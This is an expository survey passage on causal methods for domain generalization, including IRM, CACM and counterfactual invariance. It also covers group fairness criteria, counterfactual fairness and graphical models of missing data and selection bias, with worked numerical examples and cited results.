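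MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(u, u′)] + E[k(v, v′)] − 2 × E[k(u, v)].

This compares the average similarity within each distribution with the average similarity between them. For the kernel above, MMD² is zero only if P and Q are identical. Suppose P gives 0 or 2 with equal probability and Q always gives 1. Both have a mean of 1, but MMD² is 0.51 + 1 − 2 × 0.37 = 0.77.

*Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022) sorts popular methods by the condition each is meant to enforce.

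| Condition | Method | What it does in training |
|---|---|---|
| φ ⊥ D | MMD | Matches the distribution of φ(X) across domains |
| φ ⊥ D | DANN | Makes it hard for a second classifier to recognise the domain from φ(X) |
| φ ⊥ D | CORAL | Matches the covariances of φ(X) across domains |
| φ ⊥ D \| Y | C-MMD, CDANN | Do the same as MMD and DANN within each class |
| Y ⊥ D \| φ | IRM | Looks for a φ(X) on which one final classifier is optimal in every domain |
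| Y ⊥ D \| φ | VREx | Penalises differences in loss between domains |

Some of these methods enforce something other than the full condition. Equal covariances do not guarantee equal distributions. The loss can also differ between domains even if Y ⊥ D | φ holds, because one domain may contain harder cases. Researchers also use such penalties for fairness, with a characteristic such as gender in place of the domain.

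### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant causal prediction tests every subset of the candidate variables, which is impractical for images with thousands of pixels. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) in 2019 to pursue the same goal by training a representation. Salaudeen and Koyejo (2024), in *Causally Inspired Regularization Enables Domain General Representations*, write the problem as follows:

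minimise the average of R_d(w ∘ φ) over the training domains d,
subject to w being the best final classifier for φ in each of those domains.

R_d is the average loss in domain d, and w ∘ φ means applying w to φ(X). In practice, researchers replace the constraint with a penalty.

The standard test uses coloured handwritten digits. The label records whether the digit is at least 5, but it is wrong for 25% of images. Colour agrees with the label in 90% of images in one training domain, 80% in the other and 10% in the test domain.

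A classifier that uses only colour is right 85% of the time in training, compared with 75% for one that uses only shape. Combining the two does not help, because colour is the stronger evidence whenever they disagree. Ordinary training therefore favours colour, and the resulting classifier's accuracy falls to 10% in the test domain. IRM should reject colour, because colour matches the label 90% of the time in one training domain and 80% in the other, so no single w is optimal in both. Shape matches the label 75% of the time in every domain.

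This reasoning is less reliable when there are many spurious features. With few training domains, some combination of spurious features may have the same relationship with the label in all of them. Salaudeen and Koyejo cite proofs that IRM may need about as many domains as the spurious features have dimensions. IRM can also fail in simple cases. In their simulation with one causal feature, one spurious feature and two domains, the correct weights were 1.04 for the causal feature and 0 for the spurious one. Ordinary training gave 0.29 and 0.71, and IRM gave 0.28 and 0.71.

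### Four relations between an attribute and the label

Kaur and colleagues consider attributes A, such as colour, rotation or background, that affect the input but do not cause the label. Their graph contains X_C → Y and X_C → X ← A, and the domain D can affect A. The independence condition that X_C satisfies depends on how A is related to Y.

| Relation | Link between Y and A | Example | Constraint |
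|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | none | A hospital's method of staining tissue slides | X_C ⊥ A, also given Y |
| Causal | Y → A | A background chosen to suit the bird in the picture | X_C ⊥ A \| Y |
| Confounded | Y ← C → A | The region shown in satellite images of land use | X_C ⊥ A |
| Selected | Y → S ← A, with S = 1 | A website that keeps photographs of rare birds and well-lit photographs | X_C ⊥ A \| Y |

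The collider X blocks the path X_C → X ← A in all four cases, so the cases differ in the path through Y. For a causal attribute, X_C → Y → A is open until we condition on Y. For a confounded attribute, Y is a collider on X_C → Y ← C → A, so we must not condition on it. For a selected attribute, every row of data has S = 1, which opens X_C → Y → S ← A, and conditioning on Y blocks it again.

If the causal features also differ between domains, the path X_C ↔ D → A is open, so every constraint in the table must also condition on D. If the attribute is the domain itself, conditioning on it does not help, which is why Mahajan and colleagues compared images of the same object instead.

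Kaur and colleagues conclude that no single independence constraint is valid for all four relations. X_C ⊥ A fails for causal and selected attributes, and X_C ⊥ A | Y fails for confounded ones. Their theorem is slightly broader than the proof supports, because the proof covers only independencies between X_C and an attribute. Their definition of the problem assumes that P(Y | X_C) is the same in every domain, so Y ⊥ D | X_C holds for all four relations. IRM can still fail, since satisfying that condition in a few training domains does not guarantee it elsewhere.

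The constraints are also provably necessary. Any function of X_C alone satisfies every independence that X_C satisfies, so a predictor that violates one of these independences must also depend on A. Its loss then changes under some distribution that has the same P(Y | X_C) but a different relationship between A and Y.

### Choosing the penalty from the graph

Their algorithm, Causally Adaptive Constraint Minimization (CACM), has two phases:

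1. For each observed variable other than Y, check whether the graph d-separates it from X_C. If not, look for a set of other observed variables, possibly including Y, that separates them. Record the resulting independence.
2. Train the classifier with a penalty for each recorded independence.

If the data fit the graph described above, the user only has to say which of the four relations applies to each attribute. For a causal attribute, the penalty is the sum of

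MMD(P(φ(X) | A = a, Y = y), P(φ(X) | A = a′, Y = y))

over all pairs of attribute values a and a′ and all classes y, calculated separately in each domain. The algorithm needs the attribute's values during training but not afterwards.

Data can show whether an attribute is independent of the label, but the other three relations are harder to tell apart. We can distinguish them if we have recorded every attribute, all attributes correlated with the label are of one type, and the causal features do not vary with the domain. In that case, Y ⊥ D | A indicates selection. If that independence does not hold, X ⊥ D | {A, Y} indicates a causal attribute, and if neither holds, the attribute is confounded. These inferences rely on faithfulness. If the causal features do vary with the domain, the user has to know the relation from other sources.

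### What the adaptive penalty achieved

The main experiment in 2022 combined two shifts. The training images were rotated by 15° and 60° and the test images by 90°, while colour varied as in the standard test. Rotation is an independent attribute, and colour is a causal one. The table gives accuracy in the test domain.

| Method | Colour only | Rotation only | Colour and rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
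| Ordinary training | 30.9% | 61.9% | 25.2% |
| IRM | 50.0% | 61.2% | 39.6% |
| MMD | 29.7% | 62.2% | 24.1% |
| C-MMD | 29.4% | 62.3% | 32.2% |
| CACM | 70.4% | 62.4% | 54.1% |

When only colour shifted, CACM came close to 75% accuracy, the most that the label noise allows. When both colour and rotation shifted, it more than doubled the accuracy of ordinary training, but guessing would give 50%. When only rotation shifted, the choice of method made little difference.

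Another experiment used small NORB, a collection of photographs of toys. Lighting was correlated with toy type in training but not in the test domain. Because lighting is a causal attribute and each domain contains different toys, the correct constraint conditions on both Y and D.

| Constraint on φ(X) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| φ ⊥ A | 72.7% |
| φ ⊥ A \| D | 76.2% |
| φ ⊥ A \| Y | 79.7% |
| φ ⊥ A \| Y, D | 85.4% |

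Ordinary training reached 65.5%, so even the incorrect constraints helped, probably because they used the recorded lighting conditions. But they were less reliable when λ was large. Accuracy under φ ⊥ A | D then fell below 40%, while accuracy under the correct constraint stayed about the same. In the coloured digits, the domains shared the same population of digits, and conditioning on D as well as Y made little difference (70.4% against 69.7%).

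When both lighting and camera angle shifted, CACM reached 69.6%. Ordinary training reached 64.0% and beat 13 of the 14 other methods.

These comparisons favour all the methods, because Kaur and colleagues tried 20 random settings per method and chose among them using held-out data distributed like the test domain. Someone preparing a model for an unknown hospital has no such data. CACM also received attribute labels that most of the other methods did not. In a synthetic test where the other methods could use the attribute to define their domains, the best of them reached 75.0% and CACM reached 89.3%, so the extra labels do not explain all of CACM's advantage.

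### Why satisfying the constraints is not enough

A predictor can satisfy every constraint we impose and still fail in a new domain, sometimes because it relies on a spurious attribute nobody recorded. For example, penalizing an image classifier for relying on colour doesn't stop it from relying on a watermark in the corner of the image.

A representation can also satisfy an independence constraint even though changing the attribute changes its value. Let X_C be a fair coin, let Y equal X_C, and let A be an attribute that is independent of X_C and equals 1 in 10% of cases. The representation φ = X_C xor A is 1 with probability 1/2 for either value of A, so φ ⊥ A holds exactly. φ predicts Y correctly 90% of the time, but in a new domain where A is always 1, its predictions are always wrong. The constraint φ ⊥ A | Y would exclude this representation, but it is not valid for a confounded attribute.

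Counterfactual invariance, which Veitch and colleagues introduced in 2021, rules out such cases directly. Let X(a) be the input we would have seen if the attribute had been a. A predictor g is counterfactually invariant if

g(X(a)) = g(X(a′)) for all values a and a′.

The representation in the example violates counterfactual invariance because changing A always changes φ. But we rarely observe the same case with different values of A, so we cannot confirm counterfactual invariance from ordinary data. With independence constraints, we can test only some of its consequences. If we can alter the attribute ourselves, for example by rotating an image, we can train the model to give the same output for the original and altered versions.

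### Which invariance suits which structure

In *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, Wang and Veitch (2022) ask when each of the three common conditions is correct. They assume that an unobserved variable U affects both the label and the spurious attributes, and that domains differ only in the distribution of U. They prove that three families of causal graph satisfy these assumptions. X_inv is the part of the input that the spurious attributes do not affect.

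| Structure | Example | Same in every domain | Matching condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | An eye disease changes a photograph of the retina | P(X_inv \| Y) | φ ⊥ D \| Y |
| Confounded outcome | Readers judge whether a review is helpful | P(X_inv) | φ ⊥ D |
| Confounded descendant | Medical tests measure both causes and effects of a disease | P(Y \| X_inv) | Y ⊥ D \| φ |

In the eye-disease example, conditioning on Y blocks the path D → U → Y → X_inv. In the review example, the text influences the reader's judgement, so Y is a collider on X_inv → Y ← U ← D and conditioning on it would open the path. Kaur and colleagues similarly find that if the label causes the features X_C instead of the reverse, the constraint for a confounded attribute also has to condition on Y.

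Imposing the wrong condition can remove useful information. If a disease is more common at one hospital than at another, as in the earlier example, a representation that identified it perfectly would have a different distribution at each hospital. A penalty for violating φ ⊥ D would therefore push the model away from that representation.

### Learning without recorded attributes

Salaudeen and Koyejo try to avoid the need for attribute labels. Their method trains two representations, φ_G for general features and φ_S for spurious ones, and minimises the sum of three terms:

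- the loss of a classifier that uses φ_G and is shared by all domains
- the loss of separate classifiers for each domain, which use φ_G and φ_S together
- a penalty for dependence between φ_G and φ_S within each class and domain.

The domain-specific classifiers encourage the two representations to together capture all the useful information, and the penalty encourages the method to separate that information correctly. Only the shared classifier makes predictions in a new domain.

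The condition φ_G ⊥ φ_S | {Y, D} follows from d-separation in the graphs considered. The conclusion that only the correct division of features into φ_G and φ_S satisfies it also depends on assuming faithfulness and that both sets of features can be recovered from the input.

They distinguish these graphs from easier ones in which the spurious features contain no information about Y beyond what the general features provide. Ordinary training should be enough for those easier graphs.

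On the coloured digits, Salaudeen and Koyejo's method was 45.1% accurate in the worst domain, compared with 10.0% for ordinary training and 9.9% for IRM. They chose the settings that best satisfied their independence condition, because accuracy on the training domains is a poor guide when the spurious feature is the better predictor there. When they used data from the test domain to choose settings instead, worst-case accuracy rose to 65.7%, so the choice of settings can change the result by about 20 points.

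On wildlife photographs from cameras at different locations, the worst-case accuracies were much closer, at 40.4% for their method, 39.9% for the best alternative and 35.1% for ordinary training.

The choice of training domains matters too. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022), an earlier version of the method's paper, added a coloured-digit domain in which the correlation was reversed. The methods' worst-case accuracy then came much closer to their typical accuracy.

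### Comparisons with ordinary training

In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine algorithms on seven multi-domain datasets in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. Ordinary training, when carefully implemented, matched the best published results. They argued that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings, because no data from the new domain are available to guide that choice.

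Nastl and Hardt tested causal features directly in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024). They used 16 prediction tasks on tables of data about health, employment, education and politics. For each task, they used existing research to decide which features caused the target. Of the 25 features for predicting diabetes, for example, they considered 17 at least arguably causal, including four that were clearly causal. Another six, such as high blood pressure, were probably effects of diabetes.

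Models restricted to causal features were less accurate in the training domains than models that used every feature, and they never did better in new domains. Adding effects of the target to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains. On the tasks with enough domains to train them, IRM and VREx generally did no better than standard models that used only causal or arguably causal features.

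Nastl and Hardt say that this does not contradict the theory. If the causal features include all causes of Y, and new domains may change the features by any amount, the theory guarantees that a model based on the causes has the smallest possible worst-case error. But a real new domain may differ only mildly, and then a model that also uses effects of Y can be more accurate.

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) re-examined three of the tasks with the largest gaps. Many features labelled causal were among those whose relationship with the target changed most between domains, while many non-causal features had stable relationships. They suggest that wrong labels or hidden common causes explain this.

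Their reply explains the result, but the result is just as relevant in practice because we cannot restrict a model to stable features that experts fail to identify. Machlanski and colleagues also simulated data in which the causal model performed best, but to do so they reversed the sign of every non-causal feature's contribution in the test domain.

### The dispute about benchmarks

Another response is that the usual tests do not contain the problem these methods address. On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate in the training domains are also more accurate in the new domain, a pattern called accuracy on the line. The coloured digits would produce the opposite pattern, because relying on colour raises training accuracy from 75% to 85% and lowers test-domain accuracy from 75% to 10%.

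In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) conclude that most are. They derive conditions under which a change of domain reveals whether a model relies on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the popular benchmarks they examined still show it. They recommend building tests around natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change the spurious correlations.

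A benchmark average can also hide such changes. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds or thousands of models per data set and searched for test examples on which the usual positive correlation between accuracy in the training setting and accuracy in a new one became negative. For chest X-rays, the correlation between accuracy in the training hospitals and in the new hospital was 0.86 across all 71,433 test images, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. For a collection of photographs and drawings, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation contained only 6% of the images.

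The researchers used separate models to select the examples and to measure the correlation, so chance differences between models do not explain the result. But a search designed to find such examples does not show that spurious correlations caused the reversal.

The critics are right that a benchmark without harmful changes in correlation cannot show the benefit of removing spurious features. But testing only on benchmarks with such changes would not show how often they occur in practice, and someone deciding whether to use a penalty needs evidence on both points.

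### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent results still do not support any of these penalties as a general replacement for ordinary training. The penalties help most when a simple attribute, such as colour or background, is strongly correlated with the label and that correlation changes sharply between domains. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) gives theoretical reasons for this and suggests that the subtler, higher-dimensional changes in many standard benchmarks are harder to handle.

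In its experiments, IRM's advantage over ordinary training also shrank as the training set grew. On one version of the coloured digits, IRM reached 72.0% and ordinary training 69.0% with 500 training examples. With 2,000 examples, they reached 91.0% and 90.0%. Removing the colour from the images gave 82.0% with 500 examples and 93.0% with 2,000, so removing a spurious attribute may work better than a penalty when the attribute is known and easy to remove.

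However, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can cause large errors in new domains, and that larger data sets may make these errors worse.

Imposing the conditions also doesn't fully protect a model against the worst case. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) calculated the worst-case error of coloured-digit classifiers in a domain where colours are assigned differently. The error was about 95% for ordinary training and 65% for IRM, compared with 50% for guessing.

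Matching φ(X) across domains while ignoring the label has done poorly in a related setting, where training includes unlabelled data from the new domain. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports that several existing methods did worse than ordinary training when spurious correlations were present. It says methods such as DANN do poorly because they align attributes like background or colour instead of the causal features. The paper's method, which is trained to handle a range of plausible new distributions, did better than ordinary training on all three of its benchmarks.

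Models pretrained on large parts of the web make the comparison harder. They have greatly improved benchmark results, but *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* notes that it is unclear how much of the gain comes from better methods rather than better pretraining. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* adds that web-scale training data may already include the supposedly new domains. That paper therefore uses training sets that exclude the visual styles in the test, so that test accuracy reflects how a model handles styles it has not seen.

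## Choosing fairness criteria and handling missing data

If we replace the domain with a protected attribute such as race or gender, the independence conditions from the previous section become the most common tests of whether an algorithm treats groups fairly. We need a causal graph to choose among these tests. We also need one to work with incomplete records, because what we can learn from them depends on why the values are missing.

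### Three criteria as independencies

Let A be the protected attribute, Y the outcome and R the predicted score or decision. *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, reduces dozens of proposed criteria to three.

| Criterion | Independence | What it requires of a yes-or-no decision |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | R ⊥ A | Equal acceptance rates |
| Equalized odds | R ⊥ A \| Y | Equal acceptance rates among people with the same outcome |
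| Sufficiency, or calibration | Y ⊥ A \| R | Equal outcome rates among people who received the same decision |

Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) because they considered demographic parity seriously flawed. A company can achieve demographic parity by selecting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other at the same rate. And if two groups repay loans at different rates, a perfect prediction of repayment violates demographic parity, though it always satisfies equalized odds.

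Equalized odds and sufficiency conflict if A and Y are dependent and every combination of A, R and Y has positive probability. The proof uses the intersection rule:

1. Suppose both criteria hold, so that A ⊥ R | Y and A ⊥ Y | R.
2. By intersection, A ⊥ {R, Y}.
3. By decomposition, A ⊥ Y, which contradicts the assumption that A and Y are dependent.

The earlier example of two hospitals with different prevalence shows this conflict, with the hospital as A and the visible sign as R. The sign satisfied equalized odds, but a patient with the sign had a 31% chance of being sick at one hospital and an 80% chance at the other.

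The positivity condition excludes perfect predictors, which satisfy both criteria. For yes-or-no decisions, *Classification* replaces positivity with the weaker condition that the classifier produces some false positives. A classifier that is always wrong also satisfies both criteria, an exception the proof misses.

If A and Y are dependent, demographic parity and sufficiency conflict even without positivity, because contraction combines A ⊥ R and A ⊥ Y | R into A ⊥ {R, Y}, which implies A ⊥ Y. Under the same dependence, demographic parity and equalized odds conflict if Y has only two values and R carries any information about it. With three outcomes, both can be satisfied. For example, suppose low, middle and high outcomes make up 40%, 20% and 40% of one group and 20%, 60% and 20% of the other. If a school accepts 20%, 50% and 80% of people with these respective outcomes in both groups,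 it accepts half of each group.

These conflicts hold for any distribution, so they require neither the Markov condition nor faithfulness. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved an early version in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), during a public controversy over COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still treats the incompatibility as one of the field's foundational results.

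### What an accurate predictor can satisfy

Suppose A affects income X, which affects whether a borrower repays a loan, Y. The lender bases the decision R on income alone, so the graph is A → X → Y with an arrow X → R. In group 1, 80% of people have a high income, and in group 2, 40% do. In both groups, 90% of people with a high income and 50% of the others repay. The lender accepts everyone with a high income.

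Sufficiency holds because X d-separates Y from A, and X can be inferred from the decision R. In each group, 90% of accepted applicants repay. Independence and separation fail because the path R ← X ← A is open with or without conditioning on Y. The lender accepts 80% of group 1 and 40% of group 2, which violates independence. Among applicants who would repay, it accepts 88% of group 1 and 55% of group 2, which violates separation.

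Now suppose A affects only how the outcome is recorded. A risk factor X affects whether someone reoffends (T), and the official record Y depends on T and A. The graph is X → T → Y ← A. In both groups, half of the people have the risk factor, and the reoffending rate is 60% with it and 20% without it. The police record 90% of the offences in group 1 but 50% of those in group 2. The predictor flags everyone with the risk factor.

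| Criterion | Loans | Reoffending, using true offences | Reoffending, using the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| R ⊥ A | fails | holds | holds |
| R ⊥ A \| outcome | fails | holds | fails |
| Outcome ⊥ A \| R | holds | holds | fails |

If we compare the predictions with true offences, all three criteria hold because A is unrelated to both the risk factor and T. Sufficiency fails if we use the records instead, because 54% of flagged people in group 1 have a new offence on record, compared with 30% in group 2. Equalized odds also fails, because conditioning on the collider Y connects R with A. Among people without a new recorded offence, the predictor flags 36% of group 1 and 44% of group 2.

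A model trained on the records with access to A would satisfy sufficiency again. It would score people with the risk factor at 54% in group 1 and 30% in group 2, although they are equally likely to reoffend. Sufficiency with respect to biased records therefore favors models that reproduce the bias.

Ordinary training often comes close to sufficiency without a fairness constraint if the features reveal group membership. *Classification* reports that a standard model that predicted income from US census data was close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups. Requiring sufficiency may therefore change little in practice, but the other criteria can reduce profits. In Hardt and colleagues' study of credit scores, using a single threshold for everyone was more profitable than satisfying equalized odds, which was more profitable than satisfying demographic parity.

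### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues proposed counterfactual fairness in 2017. It requires that each person would have received the same prediction if they had belonged to a different group. This is counterfactual invariance with a protected attribute as the variable that changes, so ordinary data again cannot confirm it.

*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) derives which group criterion can be used in place of counterfactual fairness. It assumes that A has no common cause with the other variables and that, given A, the input carries information about Y only through X₀, the part of the input that A does not affect. A counterfactually fair predictor can use only X₀, so we can look for the criterion by checking what d-separates X₀ or Y from A.

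| Source of the link between A and Y | Example | Relevant path | Matching criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | Police record crimes at different rates by race | X₀ → T → Y ← A | Demographic parity |
| Selection on the label | Disease and social status both affect who gets a laboratory test | X₀ → Y → S ← A, with S = 1 | Equalized odds |
| Selection on the predictors | Finances and group membership both affect who uses a bank | Y ← X₀ → S ← A, with S = 1 | Calibration |

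In the top row, the collider Y blocks the path, so X₀ ⊥ A. In the middle row, conditioning on Y blocks the path, as it did for the selected attributes in the previous section. In the bottom row, conditioning on X₀ blocks the path between Y and A.

With measurement error or selection on the label, the Markov condition is enough to show that every counterfactually fair predictor satisfies the matching criterion. So if the graph is correct, a predictor that violates the criterion is not counterfactually fair. We need faithfulness to conclude that a predictor that satisfies the criterion is counterfactually fair. Faithfulness rules out cases like the exclusive-or representation in the previous section, which was independent of the attribute even though changing the attribute always changed the representation.

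Anthis and Veitch's claim about calibration is too strong. A predictor that gives everyone the same score is counterfactually fair, but it isn't calibrated by group if the groups have different outcome rates. Counterfactual fairness implies calibration by group only if the prediction keeps all the information that X₀ contains about Y.

They tested the theory on income data to which they added a simulated protected attribute and the three kinds of bias. Their fair predictor averages an ordinary model's predictions for a person under each value of A. Its gap between groups on the matching criterion was at most 0.004, while gaps on the other criteria ranged from 0.08 to 0.82. Fairness also improved accuracy in some cases. With measurement error, the fair predictor was 82.0% accurate on unbiased data, compared with 80.3% for the ordinary model, although it was less accurate on the biased data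 (77.0% against 82.8%).

Later papers appear to disagree about how counterfactual fairness relates to demographic parity. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) cites a 2023 result by Rosenblatt and Witter and concludes that the two are equivalent, but *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) says that counterfactual fairness does not necessarily produce fairness between groups.

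The graph explains much of this disagreement. If A is related to the input only through its own effects, then X₀ ⊥ A, and counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves this implication for a model of university admissions without confounding. But selection or another attribute correlated with A can connect X₀ with A. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) derives how such an attribute can make a counterfactually fair classifier violate equalized odds. The cited equivalence is also weaker than it sounds, because its second half states only that one can modify any algorithm with demographic parity to make it counterfactually fair.

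Counterfactual fairness can also be ambiguous. Anthis and Veitch ask what it would mean for a Black defendant to have been White. He might have been born to different parents who were White, or his own parents might have been White, and he might or might not have grown up in the same neighbourhood. Even with a clear definition, the counterfactual prediction depends on the causal graph. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) considers cases where the graph is uncertain, and describes how to measure unfairness by simulating each person's counterfactual and counting how often the prediction switches from negative to positive or the reverse.

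### Identical data from different causes

Hardt and colleagues also showed that the three group criteria cannot distinguish some situations that most people would judge differently. They constructed two scenarios in which A and Y each equal 1 or −1, and A is equally likely to be either.

In the first scenario, the graph is A → Y → X₂. Y equals A with probability 88%, and X₂ (a driving record, for example) is Y plus normal noise with variance 1. The most accurate score is X₂ + A, so a person's group raises or lowers their score.

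In the second scenario, the graph is A → X₃ → Y. X₃ might be wealth, and the most accurate score is X₃ itself, which does not use the group once wealth is known. Hardt and colleagues gave X₃ the same distribution as X₂ + A, and made Y depend on X₃ as it depends on X₂ + A in the first scenario.

A, Y and the best score R therefore have the same joint distribution in both scenarios. In the group with A = 1, R averages 2 for 88% of people and 0 for the rest. In the other group, it averages −2 for 88% and 0 for the rest. Any test that uses only A, Y and R must therefore give the same result in both scenarios. The best score that satisfies equalized odds is also the same, R − A. Subtracting A removes the use of group membership in the first scenario, but in the second it gives equally wealthy people different scores because of their group.

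In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017), Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues used causal graphs to distinguish the two scenarios. The user designates "resolving" variables, through which A may acceptably influence the prediction. A prediction shows unresolved discrimination if a sequence of arrows leads to it from A without passing through a resolving variable. If wealth is resolving, the first scenario has unresolved discrimination because the score uses A directly, while the second has none. They proved that, in general, no criterion based only on the joint distribution can detect this difference, even when that distribution includes the features.

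This result depends on a failure of faithfulness, because the two graphs imply different independencies. In the first scenario, an arrow joins A and Y, but Y ⊥ A | R holds because the best score already contains all of A's information about Y. Kilbertus and colleagues argue that such failures arise naturally when people design predictors. For example, if a proxy for A, such as a name, affects a feature X with slope β, a predictor can use X − β × proxy so that the proxy's effect through X and its direct effect cancel.

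The objection is convincing. A group criterion can show that a predictor is incompatible with a graph and a definition of fairness, but the graph and the choice of acceptable paths need support from other evidence. Assuming faithfulness does not solve this problem, although it is common. *CausalPre* (2025), which adjusts training data to make predictions causally fair, assumes both halves of the perfect-map assumption and notes that earlier methods did too.

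### Drawing why values are missing

Handling missing values requires a similar judgement about causes. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (Mohan and Pearl, 2018) adds a variable to the graph for each variable that has missing values. For a variable Y, the added variable M_Y is 1 if Y is missing and 0 if we have its value. Arrows into M_Y represent the reasons Y may be missing.

Statisticians have sorted missing data into three categories since Donald Rubin's work in 1976. Mohan and Pearl define these categories as d-separation statements. Let V be the variables with complete values, W those with some missing values, U the hidden variables, and M the missingness variables.

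| Category | Definition | Example from a school survey |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | {V, W, U} ⊥ M | Students accidentally lose their questionnaires |
| Missing at random | {W, U} ⊥ M \| V | Teenagers refuse to report their weight, and the school knows everyone's age |
| Missing not at random | Neither statement holds | Obese students are reluctant to report their weight |

"Missing at random" is a misleading name, since in the second example the chance of a missing value depends on age. In the third example, a variable affects whether its own value is missing, which researchers call self-masking. *Generalizing Identifiability Results in Causal Discovery from Complete Data to Missing Data* (2026) still uses these definitions and notes that ignoring missing data in the second and third categories generally creates false associations. This affects algorithms that learn graphs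 by testing only complete records, because they condition on M = 0, and M may be a collider.

### What complete records can show

Suppose a school has 500 younger and 500 older students, and 10% of the younger and 30% of the older students are obese. X is the age group and Y is obesity. The table shows what we find in two cases if we drop every student who did not report their weight. In the first case, 90% of younger and 50% of older students report it. In the second, 50% of obese students and 90% of the rest report it.

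| Share who are obese | All students | Reporting depends on age | Reporting depends on obesity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 10% | 10% | 5.8% |
| Older | 30% | 30% | 19.2% |
| Overall | 20% | 17.1% | 12.2% |

When reporting depends on age, the graph is Y ← X → M_Y. X d-separates Y from M_Y, so P(Y | X) among the complete records is correct. P(Y) among the complete records is wrong because those records underrepresent older students. We can correct it by weighting the two age groups by their true sizes, which gives 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 20%.

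When reporting depends on obesity, the graph is X → Y → M_Y, and conditioning on X does not d-separate Y from M_Y. Estimates of P(Y | X) and P(Y) from the reported values are therefore both wrong, and weighting by age gives an incorrect obesity rate of 12.5%.

Mohan and Pearl call a quantity recoverable if some procedure estimates it correctly, given enough data, for every distribution that fits the graph and gives every possible record positive probability. P(Y | X) is recoverable from complete records if Y ⊥ M | X. This conclusion requires only the Markov condition, but concluding that the complete records give a biased answer requires an actual dependence, such as obese students being less likely to report their weight.

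The three traditional categories of missing data do not determine what is recoverable. If people with high incomes hide their income, the data are missing not at random, but complete records still give the correct distribution of health at each income level, provided that health does not affect reporting except through income. We can also recover the joint distribution of X and Y even when each affects whether the other is missing, as long as X's missingness depends only on Y and Y's only on X. Under this condition, we can estimate each complete record's probability of being complete and weight the record by the inverse of that probability.

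Sometimes an additional assumption helps when the graph alone is not enough. In the obesity example, age does not affect reporting except through obesity, so P(X | Y) is correct among the complete records. Older students make up 75% of the obese students and 43.75% of the others. They also make up half of the school. If p is the overall share of obese students, then

0.5 = 0.75 × p + 0.4375 × (1 − p),

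which gives the correct value, p = 20%. Mohan and Pearl use the same method for income and work experience. It works only if X and Y are dependent, since otherwise the two percentages would be equal and p would drop out of the equation. The Markov condition is therefore not sufficient here, but we need just this one dependence rather than full faithfulness.

We cannot determine from the data alone which calculation to use. If reporting depended only on age, and the true obesity rates were 5.8% and 19.2%, we could get the same records as in the right-hand column, but the overall rate would be 12.5% instead of 20%. Mohan and Pearl conclude from similar examples that handling missing data is a causal problem, which no algorithm can solve without a model of why values are missing.

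We can sometimes refute the assumption that data are missing at random, but we can never verify it. If only one variable has missing values, we cannot test the assumption, because we never see the values we would need to compare. If two variables, B and C, have missing values, we can take the records that include B and check whether B helps predict whether C is missing, given the fully observed variables. If it does, the data are not missing at random.

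These conclusions also depend on drawing the missingness variables in enough detail. *Missing data and cluster graphs* (2026) gives an example with two variables in a group, where only the second variable's missingness depends on the group. We can recover the distribution of the first variable from its observed values, but a graph with a single missingness variable for the whole group doesn't show that this is possible.

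### Selection into the sample

Selection works the same way, except that the whole record is missing. If S = 1 for people in the sample, then P(Y | X) in the sample is correct when Y ⊥ S | X. Suppose the students who did not report their weight are absent from the data. The percentages in the table stay the same, but we can no longer correct P(Y) using the sample alone, because we do not know how many younger and older students are missing. We need the number of students in each age group from another source, such as the school register. *Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias* (2025) includes such external information in its definition of recoverability.

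Randomised experiments do not prevent selection bias if selection happens after treatment. *Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic* (2025) represents this with arrows from both treatment X and outcome Y to the selection variable S, which makes S a collider. Suppose a treatment has no effect, and half of patients recover with or without it. If 40% of treated patients who do not recover stay in the study, compared with 80% of everyone else, the recovery rate in the data is 67% with treatment and 50% without it.

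Measuring additional variables can help correct for selection, but not always. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) discusses a model of women's employment in which this correction is impossible without stronger assumptions about the equations. In another version of the model, adjusting for two further variables corrects for selection.

Selection also affects fairness tests. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) shows that a model satisfying sufficiency in the sample also satisfies it in the full population if S is d-separated from A both given R and given {R, Y}. This inference requires only the Markov condition.

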